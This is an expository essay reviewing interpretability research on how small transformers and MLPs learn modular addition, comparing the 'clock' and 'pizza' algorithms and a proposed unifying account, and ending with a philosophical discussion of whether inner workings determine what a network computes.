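Zhong and colleagues attribute the effect of width to the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. An attention weight is a single number however wide the network is, while the linear layers handle longer vectors and become more capable as the network widens. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

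Sorting networks into the two kinds also involves some judgment. The researchers describe distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of the pizza and above 0.4 as typical of the clock, but they drew the boundary at 0.6. If the two metrics disagree, they treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out a clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* later measured both metrics on many more networks and found that neither always separates constant from ordinary attention.

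If constant attention forces a network to learn the pizza, the contrast between the two models would reflect the restriction that the researchers imposed and reveal little about what transformers learn without it. To check, Zhong and colleagues extrapolated the boundary to wider networks, which suggested that a very wide transformer might learn the pizza even with ordinary attention. They trained transformers of width 1,024 with α = 1, and after several tries they got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, both typical of a pizza. This is only one network, but its attention could vary with the input, so its design didn't force the result.

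The two kinds of network also appeared when the researchers used a smoother activation function than ReLU, gave the two input positions separate embedding tables, or added an equals sign to the input. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

Some networks may combine the two algorithms. The change from pizza to clock is sharp but continuous, so some networks near the boundary have intermediate values on the metrics. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such a network could run the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. They don't analyze such a network to confirm this, but the one that Nanda and colleagues studied partly fits, since its attention heads computed products at only two of its five key frequencies.

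Other parts of the design matter besides attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained simpler networks without attention, which either added the two embeddings or concatenated them. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those that concatenated the embeddings had much higher distance irrelevance and were less likely to have circular embeddings than those that added them. In one concatenating network that did have them, the researchers isolated the circles and found that its logits looked similar to a clock's but not the same. They did not explain this third pattern.

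In 2026, Sager and colleagues obtained comparable values from networks without attention that also receive the two inputs side by side. They trained these networks with a wide range of learning rules, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network that grokked. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula barely improved the fit to the logits in the runs where they tried it. They conclude that none of their networks learned the pizza algorithm. Their evidence for the clock algorithm is less clear, because in most networks the clock formula accounted for only about 40% to 70% of the variation in the logits.

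### Networks without circles

The boundary between pizzas and clocks applies only to networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. To measure circularity, Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of the embedding table and calculated how much of each a single frequency could explain. A network counted as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

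| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line. In others, they formed looping three-dimensional shapes similar to Lissajous curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. The one-layer networks among them had also reached 100% accuracy on the held-back pairs. Zhong and colleagues treat these networks as evidence of further algorithms, "more complex" than the clock or the pizza, but didn't work out what those algorithms are.

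There may be fewer of these algorithms than the table suggests. If two circles in the embeddings are about the same size, principal component analysis can mix them, producing components that don't look circular. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) compared principal components with the Fourier transform on a modular addition network and found that they only loosely match the circles the Fourier transform reveals. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* similarly traces the Lissajous shapes to components that belong to different frequencies. An unusual shape in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a different algorithm.

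A grid does seem to be a real alternative to circles, at least in very small networks. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained constant-attention networks to add modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings, so a plot shows them exactly, without the distortion that principal component analysis can introduce. Some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and others arranged them in a grid, so that the summed embeddings of pairs with the same answer formed clusters.

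When a circle formed, the network divided the plane into wedges around the center, like pizza slices, and assigned each wedge an answer. Between 0% and 18% of networks formed circles, depending on the strength of weight decay. Those networks answered 60% to 77% of the held-out sums correctly on average, compared with 18% to 52% for the rest. The grids are thus a different, less accurate solution, and they don't show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without circles.

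### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues gave |cos t| − |sin t| as an example of how neurons could double an angle, but real networks do something more complicated. They examined one simple pizza network without attention in detail and found 44 neurons serving its largest circle. A suitably weighted sum of their outputs came close to 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the midpoint's direction, so the neurons do double the angle. But they showed this by writing out all the weights and plotting the result, which doesn't explain why those weights work.

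Yip and colleagues supplied an explanation in December 2024. They studied transformers with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 neurons, and concentrated on one whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron responded mainly to one frequency and affected the logits mainly through the same frequency. Each neuron could therefore be summarized by two waves, one for its preactivation and one for its output weights. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the waves were

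preactivation: cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

weight for candidate c: cos(wc + 2φ)

The phase, φ, differs from neuron to neuron. Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase in the second wave is almost exactly twice the phase in the first. A neuron is most active when the midpoint's direction is −φ, and it gives the biggest boost to the candidate at the angle −2φ. Each neuron's weights therefore link a direction to the answer at twice that angle.

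A single neuron does this crudely, because it is active for half of all directions and raises the scores of many candidates. But the phases are spaced roughly evenly, so the neurons together act as the thin rectangles mentioned earlier, which add up to an estimate of the area under a curve. A neuron's phase determines where its rectangle stands, its output for the given inputs and candidate determines the height, and its overall weight determines the width. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral, which has an exact solution:

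∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score for candidate c. Multiplying it by the factor left out earlier, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, gives the pizza's logit.

The network has a limited number of neurons, so its sum only approximates the integral. For the four key frequencies, the error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues also used their account to prove upper limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. These limits were much looser, between 48% and 70%. They are still below 100%, which is the error from assuming that the neurons contribute nothing, as one might without knowing what they do, so the account captures something about the network.

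They repeated the analysis on 150 more transformers with different random starting points. Of the 151 networks, 100 had the same main frequency going in and out of every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. The rest of the pattern was less consistent. Of the 100 networks without exceptions, 78 showed a close match between doubled input phases and output phases at all their key frequencies, and 54 met the test for roughly even spacing. Still, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies in those 100 networks, counted separately for each network. The account seems to describe most of these networks well, but not all.

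### A pizza with a clock's logits

In the same study, the main network's logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, which complicates the distinction between the two algorithms. Yip and colleagues resolved this by splitting ReLU with the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. When they kept only the part of the logits that came from the absolute value, the pizza formula fit better, accounting for 99% of the variation compared with 85% for the clock formula.

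The rest of the explanation is in the neurons' second-strongest frequency. Across all the networks, this was twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons. Yip and colleagues calculated that these weaker waves add a term to the logits proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This formula also describes the accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found in Model A. It contributes most to the correct answer when the inputs are nearly opposite, where the main term is close to zero.

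Suppose the extra term has 0.3 times the weight of the main one. The right answer's score then falls from 1 to 0.7 for identical inputs and rises from 0 to 0.3 for opposite inputs. The score now depends much less on the difference between the inputs, which makes it more like the clock algorithm's score, which doesn't depend on that difference at all. In Model A the extra term had nearly disappeared by the end of training, but in the network that Yip and colleagues studied it was strong enough to change which formula fit best.

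Whether that network runs the pizza algorithm depends on the definition. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in the logits, and by that standard the network is closer to a clock. Yip and colleagues call it a pizza because it adds the inputs' vectors and then doubles the angle of the result. The two definitions give the same answer for Model A but different answers for this network, which has the same basic design.

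## The case that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

The main network that Yip and colleagues studied adds its inputs as the pizza algorithm does but scores its answers more like the clock algorithm. If one network can fit both descriptions, they may not describe different algorithms. A group centered on McGill University has argued for this since May 2025, but its papers don't all make the same claim. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* puts the clock and the pizza under one general template and allows that the underlying circuits may differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, from December 2025, goes further, arguing that networks with constant and ordinary attention work in nearly the same way inside, and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice. Evidence for the template doesn't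 necessarily support this stronger claim.

### Finding a number from its remainders

The template is named after the Chinese remainder theorem. When a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, a number's remainders on division by those factors determine its remainder modulo the product. For example, since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders on division by 7 and 13 determine a number modulo 91.

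To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can therefore work with smaller numbers. Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, and 23 reduces to 10. The numbers below 91 that leave 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 also leaves 3 on division by 7, so the answer is 10.

Each remainder corresponds to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number that belongs to both sets. A circle can represent such sets. With p = 91 and frequency 35, numbers that are 13 apart land on the same point, because 35 × 13 is five times 91. The circle therefore has only 13 points, one for each remainder on division by 13. The McGill group found this circle in a network trained to add modulo 91.

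A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, since no two numbers share a point at any frequency. The researchers therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that sit next to each other on a circle. On the three main circles of Model A, the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues, neighboring numbers differ by 7, 20 and 4. The right answer to 40 + 30 is 11, and going two places in each direction from 11 gives these runs:

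| Frequency | Numbers closest to 11 on the circle |
|---|---|
| 17 | 56, 4, **11**, 18, 25 |
| 3 | 30, 50, **11**, 31, 51 |
| 44 | 3, 7, **11**, 15, 19 |

Only 11 appears in all three lists. A real network adds up its neurons' graded contributions to each candidate's logit instead of comparing lists. Each neuron responds to a broad stretch of the circle, most strongly in the middle. The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm is the general recipe of taking a few frequencies, giving each one a group of neurons tuned to different stretches of its circle, and combining their outputs.

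The recipe deliberately leaves the details open. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* compares it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The paper says that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features the recipe needs. Its appendix places the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes, while the dispute about the clock and the pizza concerns the level below. Whether two procedures that share a recipe are the same algorithm depends on how one distinguishes one algorithm from another.

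The recipe is also hard to violate. An approximate coset can be a run of almost any length. The paper's main theorem is that ReLU neurons fed by sine waves respond only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, and according to the appendix, all sinusoidal functions satisfy this. The clock and the pizza both consist of sine waves, so they would fit the recipe even if they differed in every way Zhong and colleagues proposed.

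A composite modulus allows a more demanding test, because exact cosets give cleaner results than approximate ones and networks might therefore use them more often. The researchers trained 5,000 networks to add modulo 66, and all the architectures used frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. But in 100,000 networks without attention trained modulo 91, every frequency appeared about equally often. The paper treats both results as support, the first because it suggests that networks tend toward the real theorem and the second because it suggests that prime and composite moduli lead to the same solution. Neither result is strong evidence for the recipe if the recipe fits both.

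The same group has since reported a multidimensional version of the theorem in networks that learned to add lists of numbers entry by entry, modulo a single prime (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*).

### Why a few frequencies are enough

Under this recipe, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus n. A wrong answer d places from the right one scores nearly as high at frequency f only if fd/n is close to a whole number. To score nearly as high in total, it must do so at nearly every frequency the network uses. Each additional random frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n.

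The paper gives a formula for m, the number of frequencies:

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

The condition is that, with m random frequencies, the right answer beats every other candidate by at least δm with probability ρ. If ρ is one half and δ is about 0.16, this simplifies to m > ln n, which is about 4 frequencies for n = 59, 5 for n = 113 and 8 for n = 4,013. This is a rough guide because the derivation uses approximations that are poor for some wrong answers.

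The researchers then counted the frequencies in trained networks, with moduli up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for networks without attention. The counts closely followed logarithmic curves. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the curves for constant and ordinary attention are nearly identical.

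This similarity is real, but both sides of the dispute would expect it. The calculation assumes logits that are sums of cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock's formula, and does not show how a network produces them. Zhong and colleagues also described both of their networks as combining several circles.

Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding table don't follow the logarithmic rule. They use every available frequency, or about half as many frequencies as the modulus. Adding either an embedding table or another layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and the researchers say they don't know why.

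### Neurons that add two waves

The May 2025 paper has better evidence for unification in its description of individual neurons. It models a neuron in the first MLP layer by two formulas, which together define what it calls a simple neuron:

preactivation: cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

weight for candidate c: cos(wc + φ + φ′)

The phases φ and φ′ determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. The neuron gives the biggest boost to the candidate equal to the sum of those two values. When the phases are equal, the output phase is twice the input phase, the pattern Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention networks.

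Unlike the general recipe, this formula rules out any product of a wave in a and a wave in b. It would describe the preactivations badly if the attention heads of a clock network had already multiplied the inputs.

The researchers fitted this formula to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, training ten networks at each setting in a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays. When they replaced the neurons with the fitted formulas, all ten networks still answered every sum correctly over much of the grid. Sums of waves like these worked in every layer of networks without attention, but in transformers they worked well only in the first layer. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b, the quantity that the clock computes.

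He et al. explain how training can produce such neurons. They studied networks without attention that add the two inputs at the start, using p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron begins with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, they tracked the misalignment 2φ − ψ, where φ is the phase of the neuron's input weights and ψ is the phase of its output weights.

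The cosine of the misalignment controls how fast a frequency grows, and the sine controls how fast the phases turn toward alignment. A frequency that starts strong and nearly aligned therefore grows fastest, until it dominates the neuron. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency dominates.

They prove these results for neurons that square their input, with small starting weights. An experiment supports using squaring as a stand-in for ReLU. When they replaced ReLU with x² or |x| in a trained network, it still answered every sum correctly. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the rate for guessing among 23 possible answers.

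The finished networks used all 11 possible frequencies. For squaring neurons, He and colleagues calculated what such a network's logits look like when every frequency has equal weight. Apart from an overall scale, the logit of candidate c is

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a+b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 40 + 30 with p = 59, the right answer, 11, scores 28.5. The candidates 21 and 1, which are twice 40 and twice 30 modulo 59, each score 13.75, and all the others score −1. These two false peaks, which an exact clock would not have, come from a squared version of the pizza's factor cos(w(a−b)/2).

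This account explains why the output phase should be twice the input phase. It doesn't explain why φ and φ′ should be equal in a transformer, because networks that add their inputs at the start apply the same weights to both, so the two phases can't differ.

### A disc or a torus

Whether the two phases are equal matters a great deal for the December 2025 paper *On the geometry and topology of representations*. It examines the shape that the preactivations of all neurons sharing a frequency form when plotted for every pair of inputs.

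If the phases are equal, the preactivation of a simple neuron expands to

(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

Each neuron's phase is fixed, so however many neurons the group has, their preactivations depend on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Plotted for every pair of inputs, they fill a disc.

If the phases vary independently, the group needs four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each input moves around its own circle without affecting the other.

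Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc. This projection loses information, because pairs of opposite inputs, such as 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 on the 12-hour clock face, are separate points on the torus but share the center of the disc.

The same formula shows how unequal phases help with such pairs. Another way to write the preactivation is

2 cos[(w(a+b) + φ + φ′)/2] · cos[(w(a−b) + φ − φ′)/2]

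If the phases are equal, the second factor is the pizza's cos(w(a−b)/2), and every neuron in the group is nearly silent when the inputs are opposite. If the phases are half a turn apart, the second factor becomes a sine, and the neuron responds most to opposite inputs. In a group with many different phase gaps, no difference between the inputs leaves all the neurons nearly silent.

The clock would produce neither shape. If attention had already computed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the points would form a circle with nothing inside. The paper proves that this can't happen under its assumptions, but the result follows mostly from the assumptions themselves. They require each preactivation to be a wave in a plus a wave in b, and such a sum can't depend on a + b alone. The proof is therefore evidence against the clock only to the extent that real networks fit the simple neuron formula.

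The theorem also has the disc and the torus as sharp alternatives. Strictly, any gap between the phases turns the disc into a torus, but when the gaps are small, the torus is nearly flat and looks like a disc. Real networks can fall anywhere in between, so one has to measure them.

### The disc inside the clock network

The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, including Model B, the standard example of a clock. In each network, they applied principal component analysis to the preactivations of the neurons for one frequency. In both, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. They also trained a comparison network without attention that receives the two inputs side by side. In that network, four components each accounted for about 25% of the variation, as expected for a torus.

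The most striking result in favor of unification is that Model B's attention outputs the sum of the two points at this frequency, as the pizza algorithm requires, even though it can vary with the input.

However, the plot covers only one of Model B's frequencies, 21. If a network can mix the two algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues suggested, Model B could still have a clock at another frequency despite the disc at this one.

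The December paper also added up the outputs of the neurons in each group after the ReLU. In Models A and B, the total was highest when a and b were close together and fell as they moved apart. The paper infers that the logits in both networks depend on the distance between a and b, which is the property Zhong and colleagues had used to identify the pizza.

This inference is weaker than the plot of the disc. A network computes a logit by giving each neuron's output a positive or negative weight and adding the results, and this weighted sum can behave quite differently from a plain sum of the outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured Model B's correct logits directly and found that they depend little on the distance. So Model B seems to begin with a pizza's disc and end with logits closer to a clock's. The weak extra waves that Yip and colleagues found in their network could explain this, but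 the December paper doesn't check for them in Model B.

### Phases and holes in hundreds of networks

To find out whether the two published networks were typical, the researchers trained many more networks of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, networks that add the embeddings, and networks that concatenate them.

For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that produced the strongest response. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b, so its pair lies on the diagonal of the input table. In the adding networks, every neuron's pair was on the diagonal, as the design requires. In both kinds of transformer, the pairs were close to the diagonal, with some spread, while in the concatenating networks they were scattered across the whole table.

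The constant-attention networks show this spread even though their attention adds the two vectors with equal weights. A likely reason is that the direct path around the attention heads gives the MLP layer an extra copy of the second input, which lets the two phases differ slightly.

This method locates a neuron's peak, but it doesn't test whether the neuron is simple. According to the paper, raw activations were often too noisy to fit reliably, so it assumes the simple neuron formula and reads the phases from the peak. The method would still assign a pair of phases to a neuron that also contained a wave in a + b.

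A separate test used Betti numbers, which count the holes in a shape. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow. The researchers estimated these numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random starting points for each design. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the adding networks mostly formed discs, while the concatenating networks formed tori. In later layers and in the logits, circles became more common in all the designs.

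The results for the two kinds of transformer were nearly identical, although discs persisted in later layers slightly less often with ordinary attention. But hole-counting is a coarse test because small holes are hard to detect, and the researchers attribute some apparent discs in the logits to this problem. A first-layer shape partway between a disc and a circle, with a small gap in the middle, could also be misread as a disc.

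### How close the two kinds of transformer are

The December paper's own numbers don't support its conclusion that the two kinds of transformer are very close to each other "under all metrics". The paper compares networks by maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

| Networks compared | Strongest response | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
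|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenating and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenating and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of transformer are the most similar pair in every column, but they are very close only in the first. The paper calls the gap of 0.775 in gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference" and the gap in distance irrelevance a moderate one. Zhong and colleagues designed both metrics to tell the clock from the pizza.

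The discrepancy between two sets of values can be large even if they differ only slightly, as long as they don't overlap. This helps explain why the adding networks look so far from everything else. Their gradients are always perfectly symmetric, so even a small, consistent asymmetry in other networks can produce a large discrepancy. This explanation works less well for the two kinds of transformer, because networks with ordinary attention ranged widely on both metrics, from near the adding networks to near the concatenating ones.

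The paper also interprets the adding networks in two ways. Its main text describes them as nearly the same as both kinds of transformer, because all three form the disc produced by adding two points on a circle. An appendix says that their large distance from the transformers on the older metrics implies that the transformers don't perform vector addition. The two statements conflict if "vector addition" means the same thing in each. At the very least, networks can share the disc and still differ in how their logits respond to the two inputs.

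Some details of the experiment are also inconsistent. The main text reports 703 trained networks across the four designs, but an appendix reports 703 of each design, or 2,812 in total. The distance between the two kinds of transformer in strongest response is 0.0237 in the main figure's caption but 0.0338 in the corresponding table. For a related measure based on the center of each neuron's activity, the caption gives 0.0181 and the table gives 0.0210. These discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but they make the exact values less reliable.

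A bigger limitation is that the comparison is between designs rather than algorithms. Zhong and colleagues didn't claim that every transformer with ordinary attention is a clock, and they trained one that their metrics classed as a pizza. If many of the McGill group's ordinary-attention networks were pizzas by those metrics, the two designs would look alike on average even if clocks and pizzas were different. A better test would be to select the networks that score most like clocks and check whether they also form discs. The December paper does this only for Model B, at a single frequency.

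### Before and after the ReLU

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers looked at different places in the network. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, while the McGill group found sums of waves in the preactivations, before it. These findings are compatible because the ReLU can turn sums into products, although the McGill group presents its result as a contrast with the earlier work. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on logits and gradients, which reflect everything the network does.

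Whether the disc counts against the clock depends on where the clock is supposed to do its multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* takes the clock to be the claim that attention combines the two angles before the MLP layer. The disc in Model B is good evidence against that claim, at least at one frequency, but it isn't evidence against the looser claim that the network as a whole computes cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) and uses them to score the candidates.

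*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations* argues that the clock and the pizza are successive stages of one calculation. In its account, both kinds of transformer contain pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. This fits the earlier evidence well, including the network that adds by the pizza method and scores answers by the clock method.

This claim differs slightly from saying that the two are equivalent. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a short version of the December paper, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues call clock and pizza circuits "topologically and geometrically equivalent". Taken literally, that is false of the algorithms as Zhong and colleagues defined them, since the clock's circle has a hole and the pizza's disc doesn't. It makes more sense as a claim about the networks given those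 labels.

The two kinds of transformer differ even before the ReLU. According to an appendix to the December paper, some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention combine the usual sum of waves with a wave in a + b. Producing a wave in a + b requires multiplication, so attention must be supplying some of it. The paper concludes that these networks use attention as a weak nonlinearity. Nanda and colleagues likewise traced products to two of their network's four attention heads. Zhong and colleagues' account predicts this difference between the two kinds of transformer, but a pure clock would require a much larger one.

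The same paper proposes that all four designs compute the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, through different intermediate shapes. But any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly must map the torus to the circle, including an exact clock, so the algorithms could still differ in their intermediate shapes.

### Wider networks and networks without circles

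Width could affect these results. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza more often in wider networks, which had both longer vectors and proportionally more neurons. The December paper keeps the vectors at length 128, but its list of training settings gives 1,024 neurons, twice as many as Models A and B had. Zhong and colleagues suggested that stronger linear layers favor the pizza. If so, additional neurons might favor it too, and the ordinary-attention networks in the comparison would have been more likely to learn the pizza from the start. Another appendix gives 512 neurons for some of the same measurements, so it is unclear how far this concern applies.

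The simple neuron formula also fits better in networks with more neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* tested networks with 512 to about 16,000 neurons, training 500 networks of each design at each size. Many neurons in the smaller networks contained a second, weaker frequency, which became less common as the number of neurons grew. The formula is therefore most accurate for networks much larger than the ones that started the dispute. At 512 neurons, it leaves out some of the weak waves, which mattered for the logits in the network Yip and colleagues studied.

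The remaining networks, about two-thirds of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, have embeddings that don't form circles. The May 2025 paper says it completely resolves this puzzle by tracing the embeddings' looping shapes to components with different frequencies. It demonstrates this on one network trained modulo 91.

This explains the strange plots but not why so many networks failed the test for circular embeddings. That test scores each component separately, so a network whose components were all clean waves would pass regardless of how they were paired in a plot. The networks that failed may have had several circles mixed in their components, or they may have learned something else.

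The neuron fits are more informative here, because the researchers appear to have applied them to accurate networks whether or not their embeddings were circular. If some noncircular networks kept perfect accuracy with simple neurons in the first layer, then those networks also work by adding waves, and their odd embeddings don't indicate a third algorithm. But the paper doesn't report the fits separately for networks that fail the circularity test.

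## The realist reading: inner workings settle what a network computes

If Zhong and colleagues are right, two networks can agree on every sum and still add in different ways. A realist concludes that what each network computes depends on its inner workings as well as its answers. Philosophers and cognitive scientists made the case for this view around 1980, when they were thinking about people and computer programs that imitated people.

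### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) distinguishes two ways systems can match. They are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Pylyshyn (1988) explains in *Rules and Representations* that strongly equivalent systems must also use the same algorithm and data structures, which implies that they share the same basic operations.

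A computer and a schoolchild can be weakly equivalent at addition, meaning that they give the same answers, but they aren't strongly equivalent, because the computer works in binary, with operations that nobody learns at school. Pylyshyn uses this example in *What is Cognitive Science?* to argue that a program can match people's answers without explaining how people get them.

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a stricter definition. Two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if, in any system that can run both, their intermediate states correspond one to one and occur in the same order. By this definition, adding n to a total is a different procedure from adding 2n − n to it, although the result is always the same. Owen Flanagan had argued that either rule should count as a good explanation of a computer whose outputs fit both.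 Buller replies that the rules are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer passes through.

The clock and the pizza, as Zhong and colleagues define them, are not strongly equivalent in this sense. With p = 59, 40 + 30 and 35 + 35 both equal 70, so the clock computes the same point for both pairs on every circle. After the pizza doubles the angle, however, its points for the two pairs lie in the same direction but at different distances from the center (0.93 and 1 at frequency 17). One state in the clock would therefore have to correspond to two in the pizza.

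Pylyshyn rejects the old objection that psychologists can never establish more than weak equivalence because they can observe only behavior. He argues that behavior can provide more than one kind of evidence. Besides the answer a person gives, psychologists can measure how long the person took, which can indicate how much processing the answer required.

For example, in a 1966 memory experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. This suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding a match. A search that stopped at the match would have given the same yes-or-no answers.

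Pylyshyn turns such evidence into a test called complexity equivalence. If two programs run the same algorithm, the time or memory they use should vary with the input in the same way. Passing the test is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

The test doesn't help with the addition networks, because a transformer of this kind performs the same number of operations for every pair of numbers. But researchers can read every weight and change any inner state, which psychologists can't do with people.

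### From processes to thoughts

Strong equivalence is a relation between processes. To connect processes to thoughts, realists usually turn to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. His *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) discusses two doctrines. The first, the representational theory of mind, is that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation of it. The second, the computational theory of mind, is that mental processes respond only to the form of these representations, never to their meaning.

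Pylyshyn illustrates the second doctrine with an inference. From "P or Q" and "not Q", one can conclude P, whatever P and Q stand for, so a machine can draw the conclusion by matching the shapes of the symbols. If thinking works like this, a thought has its effects through the form of an inner representation, and whether a system has such representations is a factual question about its inner workings.

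Fodor was writing about minds, and the addition networks contain nothing like a sentence in a mental language. A more modest version of his idea still applies to them, because a point on a circle stands for the number 40 and the later layers respond only to the point's coordinates.

The other classic source is Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block uses "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one was intelligent. Block argues that a machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster if it got through an hour of conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations.

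*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its processing. This argument is harder to make about addition. A table of all 3,481 answers would match the clock algorithm on every possible input, yet in an obvious sense the clock algorithm works out the sum instead of looking it up.

Block doesn't think every inner difference matters, though. He also imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but process information differently, as if their designers had made different engineering decisions. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. The lookup machine differs because it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, although Block admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is.

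The clock and pizza networks are more like the human and the Martian than like the human and the lookup machine, because both networks place the numbers on circles and compute the sum from their positions. Block's argument is therefore a good reason to distinguish either network from a lookup table, but a much weaker reason to think that the difference between the two networks matters.

### The argument from the two networks

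The realist's argument from this case has four premises:

1. The two networks give the same answer to every input.
2. The inner states that lead from input to answer have a different causal organization in each network.
3. Ablations confirm this difference.
4. What a system computes includes the steps on which its answers causally depend.

It follows that there is a fact about what each network computes that its answers don't fix.

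Premise 1 holds for the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock), because both get every sum right.

The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. The two models' gradients and correct logits differ, which suggests that their inner steps differ too, but these are measurements of the whole network and don't locate the difference. Inside Model B, the McGill group found the pizza algorithm's disc in the preactivations for frequency 21. If the two networks differ at that frequency, they do so later than Zhong and colleagues' account of attention would suggest.

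Most of the ablations in this literature are irrelevant to premise 3. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues show that their network needs its waves in a + b, but a pizza network also has to produce such waves before it can score the candidates.

Circle isolation is more useful because the two algorithms should give different results. With only one circle left, only Model A's accuracy depended on the difference between the inputs, as it should if the model uses the pizza algorithm. Pylyshyn describes a similar method in psychology, where researchers worked out the detailed steps children use to subtract entirely from their mistakes. A fully trained addition network makes no mistakes, so researchers have to damage it before they have any errors to study.

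The experiment is better evidence that the two networks differ than that Model B uses the clock algorithm, because the clock formula doesn't fully explain Model B's isolated logits.

No experiment can establish premise 4, because it is a claim about what "computes" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a version of it into their standard for explaining a network. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts match the network's own activations, layer by layer. An explanation that predicts every output correctly but describes a different algorithm doesn't meet the standard.

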